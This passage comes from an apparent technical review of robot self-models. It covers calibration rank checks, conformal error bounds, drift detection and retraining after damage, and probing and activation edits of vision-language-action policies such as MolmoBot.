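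Comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns is a quicker but weaker check. In *Robot self-calibration using multiple kinematic chains* (2018), ten poses of a simulated iCub gave one chain of joints 20 equations for 24 unknowns, which is too few. But 100 poses of the two-link arm with its elbow locked would give 200 equations for four unknowns and still not determine them all. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robot Kinematic Calibration* (2024) therefore requires both enough data points and full rank.

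Chen and Tan counted the unknowns for a separate experiment on the simulated Panda. Each of its seven axes has four unknowns, two for direction and two for position. The placement of the measuring frame and the mounting of the marker add six each. Six of these unknowns are redundant, because moving the measuring frame can cancel a shift or rotation of the whole model. This leaves 28 + 12 − 6 = 34 unknowns. Each measured pose provides six numbers, so at least six poses are needed.

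With four poses, the solutions were unstable and the median error on new poses was 42 mm. With eight poses, the median error fell to 0.012 mm. Those measurements had no noise, so eight poses may not be enough on a physical robot. With 16 poses and noise of 1 mm and 0.25 degrees, the error was 2.75 mm.

A neural network has no named lengths to which this analysis could apply, but its training data limit it in the same way. If the elbow never moved in those data, the network had no examples of what happens when it bends. An inspector can check whether it moved by plotting the recorded joint angles, without examining the network.

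### New poses within and beyond the training range

Most groups test a model on poses randomly set aside before training. This detects a model that has only memorized its examples, but the test can be too easy. If the elbow turns at 0.5 radians per second and a camera records 30 images per second, the elbow moves only about 1 degree between images. After a random split, nearly every test image will closely match one in the training data. Setting aside whole recordings, or a block of joint angles, makes the test harder.

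Poses outside the training range are harder still. With the first joint at 0, the forearm contributes 0.30 cos q2 to the tip's x position. Suppose a model has learned this contribution as a parabola that is exact at elbow angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees. Its error between 0 and 90 degrees is at most about 7 mm, so it would pass a random test in that range with a 10 mm error limit.

| Elbow angle | Error in x |
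|---|---|
| 60° | 5 mm |
| 120° | 60 mm |
| 135° | 124 mm |

A model that used the cosine formula with a forearm 3 mm too long would be off by at most 3 mm at any angle. Explicit models of rigid arms should therefore extrapolate better, provided the arm is as rigid as the formula assumes.

Chen and Tan tested each Panda joint between 4 and 61 degrees beyond the angles used for fitting, and the model still drew the arm intact. But that test compared pictures, which their experiment showed is weak evidence of accurate movement. Their 200 end-effector predictions are better evidence. The poses came from the full joint limits, which were wider than the measured ranges for most joints, so many were probably outside the fitted range. The average error was only 2.49 mm. The real JAKA arm had no comparable test, since its test images stayed within the training angles.

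Listing a range for each joint can also hide missing combinations of angles. If the first joint and the elbow both covered 0 to 90 degrees but never reached 90 degrees at the same time, that combination is new to the model. An auditor should test such combinations separately if the robot's work will require them. Results from poses the robot will never use matter much less.

### Putting a bound on the next error

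An average error of 5 mm does not show whether the next one could be 30 mm. Conformal prediction is a way to calculate a bound from measured errors. After training is finished, an engineer measures the model's error at 99 new poses and sorts the errors by size. If another pose comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the original 99. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the general rule:

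P(new error ≤ k-th smallest of N errors) = k / (N + 1)

If some errors are tied, the probability can be higher. The rule doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve, and it applies whether the model is a list of axes or a neural network.

A 95% bound requires at least 19 measured errors, and with exactly 19 it equals the largest one. With fewer, the calculation in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives an infinite bound. Chen and Tan's prediction test on the JAKA used 15 configurations, which is too few for a 95% bound, although the largest error would serve as a bound at almost the 94% level.

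The 95% is an average over all the poses the robot might use. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) explains that it does not apply to a particular test case. If 20% of the poses are near the edge of the workspace, the bound could hold for only 75% of those and all of the rest, and the average would still be 95%.

The 95% is also an average over the sets of 99 poses that the engineer might have measured. The actual coverage for one set follows a known distribution, which *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives. With 99 errors, the coverage has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points and a 44% chance of being below 95%. Using the 98th smallest error instead reduces that chance to about 4%, but gives a larger bound. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) found in practice that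 many individual failure predictors missed the level they met on average.

*Data-driven Kinematic Modeling in Soft Robots* (2025) applied conformal prediction to learned models of soft robots. On data from a soft finger, one software package's bounds covered 99% of the test cases, while another's covered 83%. The coverage is worth checking on a further set of poses before one relies on the bound.

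The most important condition is that the poses measured for the bound come from the same source as those in later use. A heavier tool or a bumped camera can break this condition. The Panda's reaching errors suggest that a new solver can too, because it may choose different postures for the same targets. If the robot's planner will choose the poses during normal work, it should also choose the 99 poses.

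### The order in which to run the tests

An auditor should start with the cheap checks, then make sure that the measurements are reliable before using them to judge the model.

| Order | Test | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare the joint angles in the training data with those the robot will use. For an explicit model, also check the rank of the identification Jacobian. | The training records and a description of the work, but no robot |
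| 2 | Draw the model in several poses and compare it with camera images. | A calibrated camera |
| 3 | Check the external reference and align its frame with the robot's. | A marker system or tracker, and poses reserved for the alignment |
| 4 | Measure repeatability, including approaches from different directions. | The physical robot with its working load, and 30 visits to each test pose |
| 5 | Compare predicted and measured hand positions, first within the training range and then beyond it. | Joint readings and new poses, but no solver |
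| 6 | Calculate a bound on the error. | At least 99 further poses, chosen as they will be in use |
| 7 | Command the robot to reach targets, first without feedback and then with it. | The solver and controller that the robot will use, and a clear workspace |

The repeatability test comes before the prediction test because repeatability limits how accurate any model can be. If the hand's position varies by 2 mm at the same joint readings, no model that receives only those readings can be accurate to 0.1 mm. If the engineers change the model after seeing the results of the fifth test, they need new poses to repeat it, since the results from the old ones influenced the changes.

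The last two measurements of the hand also help locate a fault. If the predictions are accurate but the robot misses its targets, the engineers should check the solver, the motors and the controller's settings before they retrain the self-model.

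## How do people find out that a self-model no longer fits the body?

Passing the tests in the previous section shows only that a self-model fits the body at the time of testing. Later, the gears may wear, a collision may bend a link, a mechanic may fit a longer gripper, or someone may knock the camera out of place. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, a survey of robots that keep learning after deployment, that the body can change without any explicit signal. The first sign may be that the robot gets worse at its job.

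If a collision bends the two-link arm's forearm by 5 degrees halfway along, the tip moves 13 mm. Rereading the URDF file won't reveal this, because its numbers haven't changed since the engineer approved them. Someone has to compare the model with the robot again, preferably while the robot is working.

### Predict, measure, subtract

The basic monitor uses the self-model to predict the next state of the body, such as the position of the tip. It then subtracts the prediction from the measured state and raises an alarm if the difference is too large:

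alarm if |measured − predicted| > threshold

The threshold has to allow for errors that occur when nothing is wrong. Suppose the difference in one direction normally follows a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 2 mm. A common threshold is three standard deviations, or 6 mm, and 0.27% of normal errors are larger than that. But at ten checks a second, or 36,000 an hour, that produces about 97 false alarms an hour if the errors are independent. Using a 95% bound like the one in the previous section as the threshold would produce 1,800.

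The average of n independent errors has a standard deviation of 2/√n mm, so a monitor that averages errors can use a lower threshold and check less often. The table shows how likely one check is to detect a lasting shift of 2 mm when the threshold is three standard deviations of the average.

| Readings averaged | Time between checks | Threshold | False alarms per hour | Chance of detecting the shift |
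|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 6.0 mm | 97 | 2% |
| 10 | 1 s | 1.9 mm | 10 | 56% |
| 100 | 10 s | 0.6 mm | 1 | Almost 100% |

With 100 readings, the engineer could raise the threshold to 1 mm. The monitor would then produce one false alarm in about 200 days of continuous running and still detect nearly every 2 mm shift.

Using 10-second windows delays the alarm. If the shift happens late in one window, the alarm may not come until the end of the next, up to about 15 seconds after the shift. That is too slow for a joint that has just broken, so the engineer can add a second alarm for single readings, with a threshold of 12 mm. Normal errors would set it off less than once a year, and it would respond to a 20 mm jump almost immediately.

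These figures assume that the errors are independent, but real errors often come in runs. A model that is 3 mm wrong in one pose stays 3 mm wrong for as long as the arm rests there. If each error lasted for ten readings, an average of 100 readings would contain only ten separate errors. Its standard deviation would be 0.63 mm instead of 0.2 mm, and the 0.6 mm threshold would produce more than 120 false alarms an hour. Setting the threshold from recordings of normal work is safer than using the bell-curve formula.

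The monitor should average tip errors in the forearm's own frame. If the forearm is shorter than in the model, the tip error points along the forearm. In the room's frame, that error reverses when the arm turns halfway round, so the average could be close to zero.

### An alarm that starts retraining

Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, connected this kind of alarm to automatic retraining. They use a world model, a network that predicts what the robot will sense next and how well it will score on its task. The world model covers the robot's surroundings as well as its body. A monitor compares predictions for the next 15 time steps with what happens, and starts retraining when the average sensing error or the average score error is more than three standard deviations from its recent mean.

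In one simulated test, the researchers cut the top speed of three motors in a four-legged robot's hind leg to a third. The robot walked steadily again after about four minutes of retraining on average, although one run never settled and the software ended it. When the researchers moved a controller from simulation to a physical one-tenth-scale model car, the prediction errors surged and the car crashed. Its driving stabilized after about eight minutes.

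The researchers then put socks on the car's rear wheels. The task score dropped by around 20%, but the average sensing error barely changed. The error for one variable, the car's turning rate, had a clear peak, but averaging over all the variables probably hid it. If a robot tracks 20 quantities and the error in one triples, the average rises by only 10%. Giving each quantity its own threshold would fix this, but 20 monitors like the first one above would produce about 1,900 false alarms an hour.

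A baseline that follows recent errors can also miss gradual wear. If gears loosen over six months, the baseline moves with the wear, so errors never stand out from those of the last few minutes. *EWAM* (2026) describes a robot controller that corrects itself during work and uses a threshold that rises with the variance of recent errors. This should reduce false alarms in noisy periods, but a rattling elbow would also raise the threshold, making the rattle harder to detect. Comparing current errors with those recorded on the day of approval avoids this problem.

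### Competing models of a four-legged robot

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a robot that worked out its own structure and revised it after losing part of a leg. The robot had four legs, eight motorized joints and two tilt sensors. Its self-models were explicit simulations of bodies with eight limbs, joined in chains or branching trees. The robot learned in a cycle:

1. The robot made a movement and recorded how its body tilted.
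2. The software searched for 15 candidate models that could explain all the recordings so far.
3. The software looked for the movement on which the candidates' predictions disagreed most, and the robot made that movement next.

Suppose one candidate self-model for the two-link arm has links of 0.40 m and 0.30 m, and another has them in the opposite order. Both predict the same tip position when the arm is straight, so measuring it in that pose can't show which is right. With the elbow at 90 degrees, the predictions are 141 mm apart, and a single measurement can rule one out.

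The researchers compared this method with two versions that used random movements, and allowed each version 16 movements per run. They ran each version 30 times before the damage and 30 times after it.

| How the robot chose its movements | Runs with the right structure | Average error in the damaged leg's length |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with all the modelling at the end | 7 of 30 | 5.60 cm |
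| At random, with modelling after each movement | 8 of 30 | 4.55 cm |
| By the models' disagreement | 13 of 30 | 2.17 cm |

The damaged leg's actual length was 9.7 cm. The robot used its revised model to find a new gait and kept moving forward. These results measure how well the robot relearned its body, but they don't show how soon a monitor would have detected the damage.

A person could see that the revised model had one short leg. The researchers said they used explicit simulations partly because people can check them by eye but would find it difficult to judge whether a neural network was correct. Such a check could still mislead, because even with the best method, more than half of the runs from scratch ended with the wrong structure. After the damage, the software could change only the sizes of the limbs, so it would have had to represent even a jammed joint as a change in size. Disagreement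 among the candidate models gave some warning of a bad one, but its correlation with the actual error was only 0.425.

The method in *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) also produces a result that people can check by looking at the robot, namely which legs and links are missing. It identified the damage correctly in 16 of 18 tests, taking about nine and a half minutes per test. Repeating the search was worthwhile because the results varied. When two legs were missing entirely, 8 of 10 searches found exactly that, but the other two indicated that a single link of one leg remained.

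### A deformed arm and a bent link

Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson used a neural network as the self-model of an arm with four joints. According to *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019), their university's account of the work, the arm moved at random and recorded about 1,000 trajectories of 100 points each. After less than 35 hours of training, the model matched the arm to within about 4 cm. The researchers then replaced one part with a 3D-printed piece that extended the gripper and changed its angle. The robot detected the change, retrained its model and went back to picking up and placing objects "with little loss of performance", though Evarts gives no figure for the loss.

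A person could compare the network's predictions with the arm's movements and see that they no longer matched. But the network had no entry for the new length or angle, so the person would have had to look at the arm to find the altered part. The original model's error of 4 cm suggests that the robot would have had trouble detecting a much smaller deformation from a few movements.

Task success would have been a poor way to detect that this arm's self-model no longer fit its body. Before the change, the arm succeeded in every attempt when it could correct its position between steps, but in only 44% of attempts when it relied on the self-model alone. Such corrections could also hide a worsening self-model.

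Hu, Lin and Lipson needed only one ordinary colour camera for *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023), which later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. (This is a different Hu from the one behind the neural bones.) They painted a four-joint arm black and blue, filmed it against a plain background, and used 10,000 of the images to train and validate a network. The network learned the arm's shape from silhouettes, as the G1 humanoid's occupancy model did.

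To simulate damage from an overload, the group replaced one of the robot's links with a bent, 3D-printed one. The predicted silhouette then no longer matched the image. The group retrained the network with 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 new images, and the mismatch shrank as training went on.

This experiment gave a human observer more to look at, because the group laid the predicted shape over a picture of the arm. Anyone could see where the real link bent away from the predicted one, and that the two lined up again after retraining. But the observer would have to measure the bend in the drawing, as with the scans of Chen and colleagues, and small bends would be hard to see. The camera was 1 m from the arm and had a 42-degree field of view, so each pixel of the 100 × 100 image covered nearly 8 mm. A link 2 mm out of place would have changed few pixels.

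*Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) distinguishes self-modelling from control adaptation, in which a damaged robot finds movements that work without first modelling its changed body. An observer can see that such a robot is walking again, but has no revised body model to compare with the damage.

### Is the body or the sensor at fault?

A robot uses its own sensors to notice changes in its body, and the sensors can change too. Suppose the monitor finds that the tip of the two-link arm is 10.5 mm to one side of its predicted position. A faulty elbow sensor, a bent forearm or a knocked camera could all produce this error. Two more markers can tell them apart:

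| Fault | Error at the tip | Error halfway along the forearm | Error at the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow sensor off by 2° | 10.5 mm | 5.2 mm | 0 mm |
| Forearm bent by 4° halfway along | 10.5 mm | 0 mm | 0 mm |
| Camera shifted by 10.5 mm | 10.5 mm | 10.5 mm | 10.5 mm |

The marker halfway along is just before the bend, so the bend does not move it. The marker on the base should never move, so an error there suggests a problem with the camera.

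A forearm bent by 2 degrees right at the elbow is still hard to diagnose, because every marker on it moves exactly as it would if the elbow sensor were off by 2 degrees. The engineer then has to measure the joint itself, for example by driving the elbow gently against its mechanical stop, whose angle is known. If the stop is at 149 degrees, a reading of 147 means the sensor is wrong, and a reading of 149 means the forearm is bent. A gyroscope on the forearm would not help, because a constant error in the angle doesn't affect the turning rate.

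The distinction matters even if retraining makes the predictions accurate again. If the software compensates for a faulty sensor by modeling the forearm as bent, the tip error disappears and the robot seems to have recovered. But when a mechanic later replaces the sensor, the 10.5 mm error returns in the opposite direction.

The set-up that Hu and colleagues used could confuse a camera fault with a joint fault, because their method treats turning the arm's first two joints as equivalent to moving the camera around a still robot. If someone swung the camera 2 degrees around the base, the arm would look just as it would with a 2-degree error in the first joint's reading. Fixed objects in the background could show which had happened, but the software removes the background before training. The software could also mistake a worn motor for a collision, because it registers a collision whenever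 a joint fails to come within half a degree of its target in one second.

An extra sensor can reveal a fault without showing where it is. *EWAM* checks for imaginary grasps, in which the controller is more than 85% confident that it is holding an object but the measured contact force is below 0.15 N. A dead force sensor would produce the same readings during a good grasp, so locating the fault takes a third measurement, such as a camera view of the gripper.

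### Approving a model that keeps changing

If a robot can retrain its self-model in a few minutes, the model it is using may no longer be the one an engineer approved. Nguyen and colleagues note that existing safety standards are for machines with fixed, certified behaviour. They propose a series of checks that every update would have to pass, and they want people to be able to pause updates and return the robot to a known-good version.

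Going back to an earlier self-model requires keeping the old versions. Each should be stored with a version number, its training data and its test results, and the robot's log should record which version was running at each moment. Otherwise, accident investigators could not tell which body model the robot had used. *EWAM* includes a rollback, and its software changes the network's weights only if a quality check passes. Rollback can undo a bad update, but it doesn't help if the old model no longer fits the body. When retraining failed for the simulated robot with the weak hind leg, the old model would not have fitted that leg either.

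After each update, engineers can measure the robot again in the same set of poses and compare the model's errors with those of the approved version. They have to keep these poses out of the training data. This test is especially useful for software like Domberg and Schildbach's, which deliberately retrains without data from before the change, because the model may become less accurate in postures that the robot has not used since.

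Nguyen and colleagues want to reject any update that worsens a protected, safety-critical skill, but they know of no humanoid that enforces this rule. They also propose a forgetting score, which averages how far each skill has fallen from its best level. The score should not replace the rule, because it can be small even when one skill gets much worse. If a robot has three protected skills and the success rate of one drops from 90% to 60% while the other two stay at their best levels, the score is only 10 percentage points.

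Another proposed check limits how much one update can change the model, with a tighter limit when the model is uncertain. The proposal's example is a humanoid with a replacement gripper, which would at first be allowed only small corrections. This is sensible when the cause of an error is unknown. But if the new gripper is 40 mm longer and the limit is 5 mm, the model needs at least eight updates to reach the correct length. The engineer who fitted the gripper could instead enter the new length and test the result straight away.

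Small changes can add up even if the software limits the size of each update. A model that changes by 0.5 mm every night can be 15 mm from the approved version after a month. The software should also limit the total change since a person last approved the model, and stop updating the model when the total reaches that limit.

The survey proposes, among other things, testing each update in a simulator or a learned world model before it reaches the robot, but acknowledges that this check is only as reliable as the body model behind it. For example, if a faulty elbow sensor has left the self-model with a bent forearm, a simulator built from that model will pass reaches that miss by 10.5 mm once a mechanic has replaced the sensor. Wan and colleagues found a similar trade-off across robot checks in general, where the checks that need the fewest resources and run most often tend to reveal the least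 about actual performance.

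## Does a trained robot policy contain a readable model of its body?

Engineers can test a separate self-model by comparing its output with measurements of the robot. A VLA outputs only actions, so researchers have to search its activations for what it has learned about the arm. They use probes to read that information and edit the activations to test whether the robot's actions depend on it.

### Training and testing a probe

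To train a probe for hand position, researchers put the robot in many known poses. For each pose, they record the activations at one layer of the network, as a list of numbers a, and the hand's true position y. The probe is usually a linear formula:

estimate = W a + b

Training leaves the policy unchanged and adjusts only W and b, to make this total as small as possible:

Σ |y − (W a + b)|² + λ|W|²

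The sum runs over the recorded poses. The last term penalizes large weights, which tend to fit noise, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A probe has to be scored on examples it was not fitted to. MolmoBot has two parts, a vision-language model that processes the images and the instruction, and an "action expert" that outputs the actions. An activation in the action expert is a list of 768 numbers, so a probe for one coordinate has 769 numbers to adjust. Without the penalty on large weights, it could fit 769 examples perfectly even if the activations were random. New images from a room used in fitting would also be an easy test, so *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* sets aside whole simulated houses for testing.

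The usual score is R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average position)

A probe that always predicts the average position has an R² of 0. A high R² can suggest more precision than the probe has. The MolmoBot researchers placed the hand at random over a 40 cm range in the forward direction. Positions spread evenly over that range have a standard deviation of 115 mm, so an R² of 0.92 would mean a typical error of 115 × √0.08, or about 33 mm. Chen and Tan's explicit model was far more accurate, but it received joint angles instead of images.

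### What a good score leaves open

A good score shows that the activations contain information about the hand, but the network may have done little to compute it. Suppose the two-link arm's policy receives the elbow angle q2 as an input and passes it on unchanged. With the first joint at 0, the tip's x position is 0.40 + 0.30 cos q2. Between 60 and 120 degrees, the cosine is almost a straight line, so a linear probe could calculate x to within 7 mm from the copied angle.

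The probe can also supply the body's dimensions itself. Suppose the network computes only cos q1 and cos(q1 + q2). A probe that multiplies them by the link lengths, 0.40 and 0.30, and adds the results will give the exact x position, with an R² of 1. But those lengths are in the probe's weights, and the network would compute the same two numbers if the links were any other length.

Images cause a similar problem. If the camera can see the hand, the image contains information about the hand's position before anyone trains a network on robot data. An, Jia and colleagues (2026) showed how much this matters in *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy*. They trained world models to predict the results of a robot's actions and fitted probes to the internal representation. As a control, they fitted the same kind of probe to features from ResNet-18, a network trained on ImageNet,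 a large collection of ordinary photographs.

| Simulated task and quantity | Error, task-trained network | Error, ImageNet features |
|---|---|---|
| Square, hand position | 34 mm | 29 mm |
| Square, hand orientation | 10.5° | 10.4° |
| Transport, position of first hand | 87 mm | 77 mm |
| Transport, position of second hand | 57 mm | 61 mm |
| Transport, orientation of first hand | 5.8° | 6.4° |
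| Transport, orientation of second hand | 4.0° | 5.3° |

In the one-armed Square task, the probe predicted the hand's position slightly more accurately from general image features than from the features of the network trained for the task. The results for the two-armed Transport task were mixed, with the task-trained network doing better on orientation. So a probe error of about 30 mm is no evidence that a network learned the hand's position from its robot training. Researchers need to report how accurate the same probe is with an ordinary image network or with the raw sensor readings.

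Another experiment by An and colleagues is more informative about the body. They saved 200 simulator states for each task and tried eight actions from each state. They used a fixed probe to read the hand's predicted movement from the world model, then compared it with the actual movement. The correlation was 0.81 for Square and 0.84 for Transport. An image network could not have passed this test, because it does not take actions as input and would give the same output for all eight. When the researchers deliberately gave the world model the wrong actions, its prediction error rose about 21-fold on Square and 37-fold on Transport. The eight-action test is a rough counterpart to checking a Jacobian, though a correlation can be high even when the predicted movements are consistently too large or too small.

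None of these scores shows that a policy uses the information. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the information and see what happens to the policy's actions.

### Where the hand is, from images alone

MolmoBot's vision-language part receives no joint readings, so any information it has about the arm must come from two cameras, a fixed one facing the workspace and one on the wrist.

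In ordinary runs the hand moves towards the target object, so a probe could estimate the hand's position from the object's position. To prevent this, *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* used 945 simulated scenes in which the researchers moved the arm and the object separately, combining ten arm poses with five object positions in each scene. Across these combinations, the horizontal position of one was almost useless for predicting that of the other (R² of 0.02 or less).

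The probe predicted the hand's position with an R² of 0.92 and the object's with an R² of 0.75. The error along each axis was less than the gripper's width. Because table height differs between scenes, a probe can predict part of the vertical position from the scene alone. When the researchers subtracted each scene's average, the R² stayed at 0.92 for the hand but fell to 0.57 for the object.

The paper describes the hand's position as occupying a three-dimensional subspace of the activations. When the researchers limited the probe to one, two and then three directions, the score rose sharply up to three. It rose no further, as expected, because a linear formula with three outputs can never use more than three directions. Better evidence is that moving the hand by a known amount shifted the activations in a way that a rotation and a uniform change of scale could largely predict, and that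 straight paths of the hand stayed nearly straight. Within these three directions, the activations therefore contain something close to a scale model of the space the hand moves in.

It is unclear how much of this MolmoBot learned from robot data. Within a scene, the probe could already read the hand's position at the first layer of the vision-language part, while the object's position became readable only between layers 12 and 21. This suggests that much of the information about the hand comes straight from the image features, as it did in the ImageNet control. Running the same probe on the vision-language network from before robot training would help settle this.

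The action expert does receive joint readings, and a probe recovered the hand's position from its activations almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998 and an error of 1.1 cm. This score needs the most caution, because the joint angles are among the inputs and the probe may have supplied the arm's dimensions. The scale model was also stretched, since a general linear formula predicted the shifts in activation with a relative error of 0.04, compared with 0.29 for a formula that allowed only rotation and uniform scaling.

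The hand's distance to the target object could also be read from the policy, along two nearly perpendicular directions, one for distances under 15 cm and one for longer distances. Another probe was 91.3% accurate at telling whether the gripper was touching the object, compared with 65% for always giving the more common answer.

### A wrist angle on an open arc

A probe looks at a few directions in the activations and ignores the rest, so it can miss the shape that the activations trace as a quantity changes. The paper gives a simple example. Suppose a network represents a quantity t with three numbers:

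(t, cos t, sin t)

A linear probe can read t exactly from the first number, although the three numbers together trace a spiral. Suppose someone wants to change t from 0 to π and edits only the first number. The result is (π, 1, 0), but the network's normal activation for t = π is (π, −1, 0). The edited combination never occurs in normal operation, so the later layers may respond to it unpredictably.

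The researchers turned the wrist's last joint through its full range, from −172.8 to +172.8 degrees, while holding the other joints fixed. The gripper's orientations at the two ends of this range differ by only about 14 degrees. If the network represented the gripper's orientation itself, the activations should form a nearly closed circle. In the action expert, they formed an open arc with its ends far apart.

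The arc is open partly because the wrist can never turn all the way round, which is the explanation the paper gives. The action expert also receives the joint angle as a plain number, and +172.8 and −172.8 are far apart as numbers. In a further test, the researchers overrode the joint's limit in the simulator and rotated the wrist through complete turns, so the images were identical to those at the start and only the joint reading differed. The vision-language part's activations returned exactly to their starting values, but the action expert's did not. The format of the joint reading is therefore enough to keep the arc open.

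For this joint, the open arc is arguably better than a closed circle, which an engineer might get by giving the network the sine and cosine of the angle. A wrist at +170 degrees can reach −170 only by turning back through 340 degrees, so a network that represented the two angles as neighbours could command a turn the joint cannot make.

The vision-language part had much less information about the orientation of the hand than the action expert did. In ordinary runs, a probe for the full orientation reached an R² of 0.31 in the vision-language part, compared with 0.87 in the action expert.

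### Changing the wrist angle inside the network

To find out whether the policy uses the wrist angle, the researchers changed it inside the action expert while MolmoBot was running. Adding one fixed list of numbers would not work on an arc, because the direction along it changes from point to point. They trained a small extra network to convert the activations into points on a circle and back. An edit then had four steps:

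1. Convert the current activation into a point on the circle.
2. Rotate the point by the chosen angle, such as 20 degrees.
3. Convert both the original and the rotated point back into activations.
4. Add the difference to the policy's activation at layer 9.

The robot turned its wrist in the opposite direction to the edit. After a single edit of 20 or 40 degrees in either direction, the next commands rotated the wrist by 0.33 degrees per degree of edit, with a spread of 0.08, so an edit of +40 degrees produced a turn of about −13 degrees. When the researchers repeated the edit every time the policy computed new actions, the wrist ended up between 1.0 and 1.3 times the edited angle away, again in the opposite direction.

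This makes sense if the policy treats the edited number as the wrist's current angle. Suppose the wrist is at 30 degrees, where the task requires it to be. An edit of +20 makes the internal value 50, so the policy turns the wrist back until the value returns to 30. Because the edit is still in place, the wrist is then actually at 10 degrees, which is 20 degrees off in the opposite direction from the edit. A joint sensor that read 20 degrees too high would have the same effect on an ordinary controller. The paper calls this a "belief" edit because it changes the policy's estimate of its state, not the command.

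Positive and negative edits turned the wrist in opposite directions, which random damage to the network could not easily explain. But the experiment was small. The single edits covered 28 cases in seven simulated scenes, and the repeated edits covered six scenes. For the single edits, the researchers excluded one scene in which the wrist was already rotating strongly. The edits were also fairly large, at about 19% of the size of the activation.

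This is direct evidence that a VLA acts on internal information about its own posture. It is weaker evidence of a learned body model, because the wrist angle is one of the action expert's inputs, and the edit may have changed little more than the network's copy of a sensor reading. The hand position in the vision-language part is more interesting here, because the network has to infer it from images, but the researchers only read it and did not edit it.

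### Changing the gripper command

For the gripper, the researchers worked backwards from the output. At layer 32 of the action expert, they searched for a list of numbers δ that would reverse the gripper command when added to the activations. The search minimized a sum of four penalties:

- the difference between the gripper command and the target command (open or close)
- any movement of the arm away from its current joint angles
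- jerky changes from one arm command to the next
- the size of δ

They ran this search 1,666 times in 304 simulated episodes. The gripper edits changed the command itself, without the kind of compensation seen at the wrist. The search looks for edits that reverse the command, so finding them is partly built into the method. The similarity among the successful edits is more informative. A single direction accounted for about 70% of their variation, and they pointed from the activations recorded with the gripper open towards those recorded with it closed, or the reverse. The search had not used this open/closed grouping.

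Editing along the single main direction reversed the gripper command but also disturbed the arm commands more than the full edits did. The researchers judged success by the commands the network computed, without having the simulated robot carry them out.

The same search in the vision-language part used 32 edits for each layer. By layer 20, a probe could read the coming gripper command with an R² of 0.86, and the command stayed readable in later layers. But by layer 28, the edits reversed the command no more often than a control edit did. The action expert may already have received the relevant information from earlier layers. An inspector who had only the probe's score would have picked layers where changing the activations has little effect on the gripper.

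Stopping the arm's apparent motion also affected the gripper. MolmoBot normally receives two images from each camera, taken eight steps apart. The researchers instead supplied the current image twice, so that the arm seemed to be still. The share of steps with a command to close the gripper then rose by 43 percentage points during a reach and fell by 68 points while the robot was putting an object down. The researchers' explanation is that in the training demonstrations the arm usually stops when the gripper acts, so the network treats a still arm as a cue to grasp or release. A pause mid-reach could therefore make the gripper close on nothing.

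Earlier activation edits concerned the style of a movement. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) identified neurons in OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, whose weights favoured words such as "fast", "slow" or "up". In simulation, raising the "fast" neurons moved the hand 27.73% further on average than raising the "slow" ones. Edits can therefore change a VLA's behaviour in a predictable direction, but a robot can move faster without any model of its forearm. Researchers can also replay activations from an earlier run, which can lead the arm to fixed positions, as the next section explains.

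### The same probes on recordings of physical robots

The MolmoBot experiments took place in simulation, so the researchers repeated the parts they could on DROID, a collection of recordings from physical robot arms. They ran MolmoBot and two other VLAs, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, on the recorded images and instructions. The policies did not control a robot in these tests.

| Quantity | Result across the three models |
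|---|---|
| Hand position | R² between 0.78 and 0.92 |
| Wrist orientation | R² between 0.52 and 0.69 |
| Gripper edits | 31% to 59% of the variation along one direction |
| Distance to the grasp | Separate directions for near and far in all three |

In π0.5 and MolmoAct2, edits along the main gripper direction reversed the computed command in 94% to 96% of attempts. They also disturbed the arm commands 2.4 to 4.3 times as much as the full edits did. No wrist edits were made on real-robot data, so the evidence for the compensation effect comes only from MolmoBot.

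The researchers calculated the hand positions in this comparison from the recorded joint angles, using the robot's kinematic model rather than an external reference. The probes were therefore predicting the output of a hand-written self-model. If that model placed every hand 10 mm too far forward, the probes would learn the same error and their scores would not drop.

The evidence for an open arc is also weaker here. The researchers recorded one episode in which an operator turned the wrist from −79 to +84 degrees, and the activations of both new models traced a half-open curve. But the turn covered only 163 degrees, and a network that represented the wrist angle on a perfect circle would also trace an open curve over that range. For π0.5's action expert, the curve appeared only when the researchers fixed the random noise from which the network generates its actions.

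The paper also measured how similar the shapes were across the three models, and every score was higher than for shuffled data. It acknowledges that some of this similarity comes from fitting the probes for all three models to the same labels. The results still make it unlikely that the findings about hand position and the gripper are an artifact of one simulator.

### Posture is easier to find than length

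Hand position, wrist angle and gripper opening belong to what Hoffmann calls the body state. They change from moment to moment, so researchers can train probes for them. Forearm length belongs to the lasting body model and is much harder to look for.

A probe needs examples in which the quantity varies. If every recording comes from an arm with a 0.30 m forearm, training can set all the weights in W to zero and b to 0.30. The probe will then give the right length every time without using the activations.

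A fair test would need one policy that controls several arms with different forearm lengths, such as 0.26, 0.30 and 0.34 m. Researchers could train the probe on some lengths and test it on others. They would also have to rule out that the probe was decoding the forearm's length from its appearance in the image, which the ImageNet features might allow.

Editing the policy's internal value for forearm length could then show whether the policy uses it. If the edit sets the value 20 mm too high, a policy that relies on it should stop a straight reach about 20 mm short. Camera feedback could hide the error, so it would be easiest to detect early in the movement or with the hand out of the camera's view.

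### A stable group of neurons in a four-legged robot

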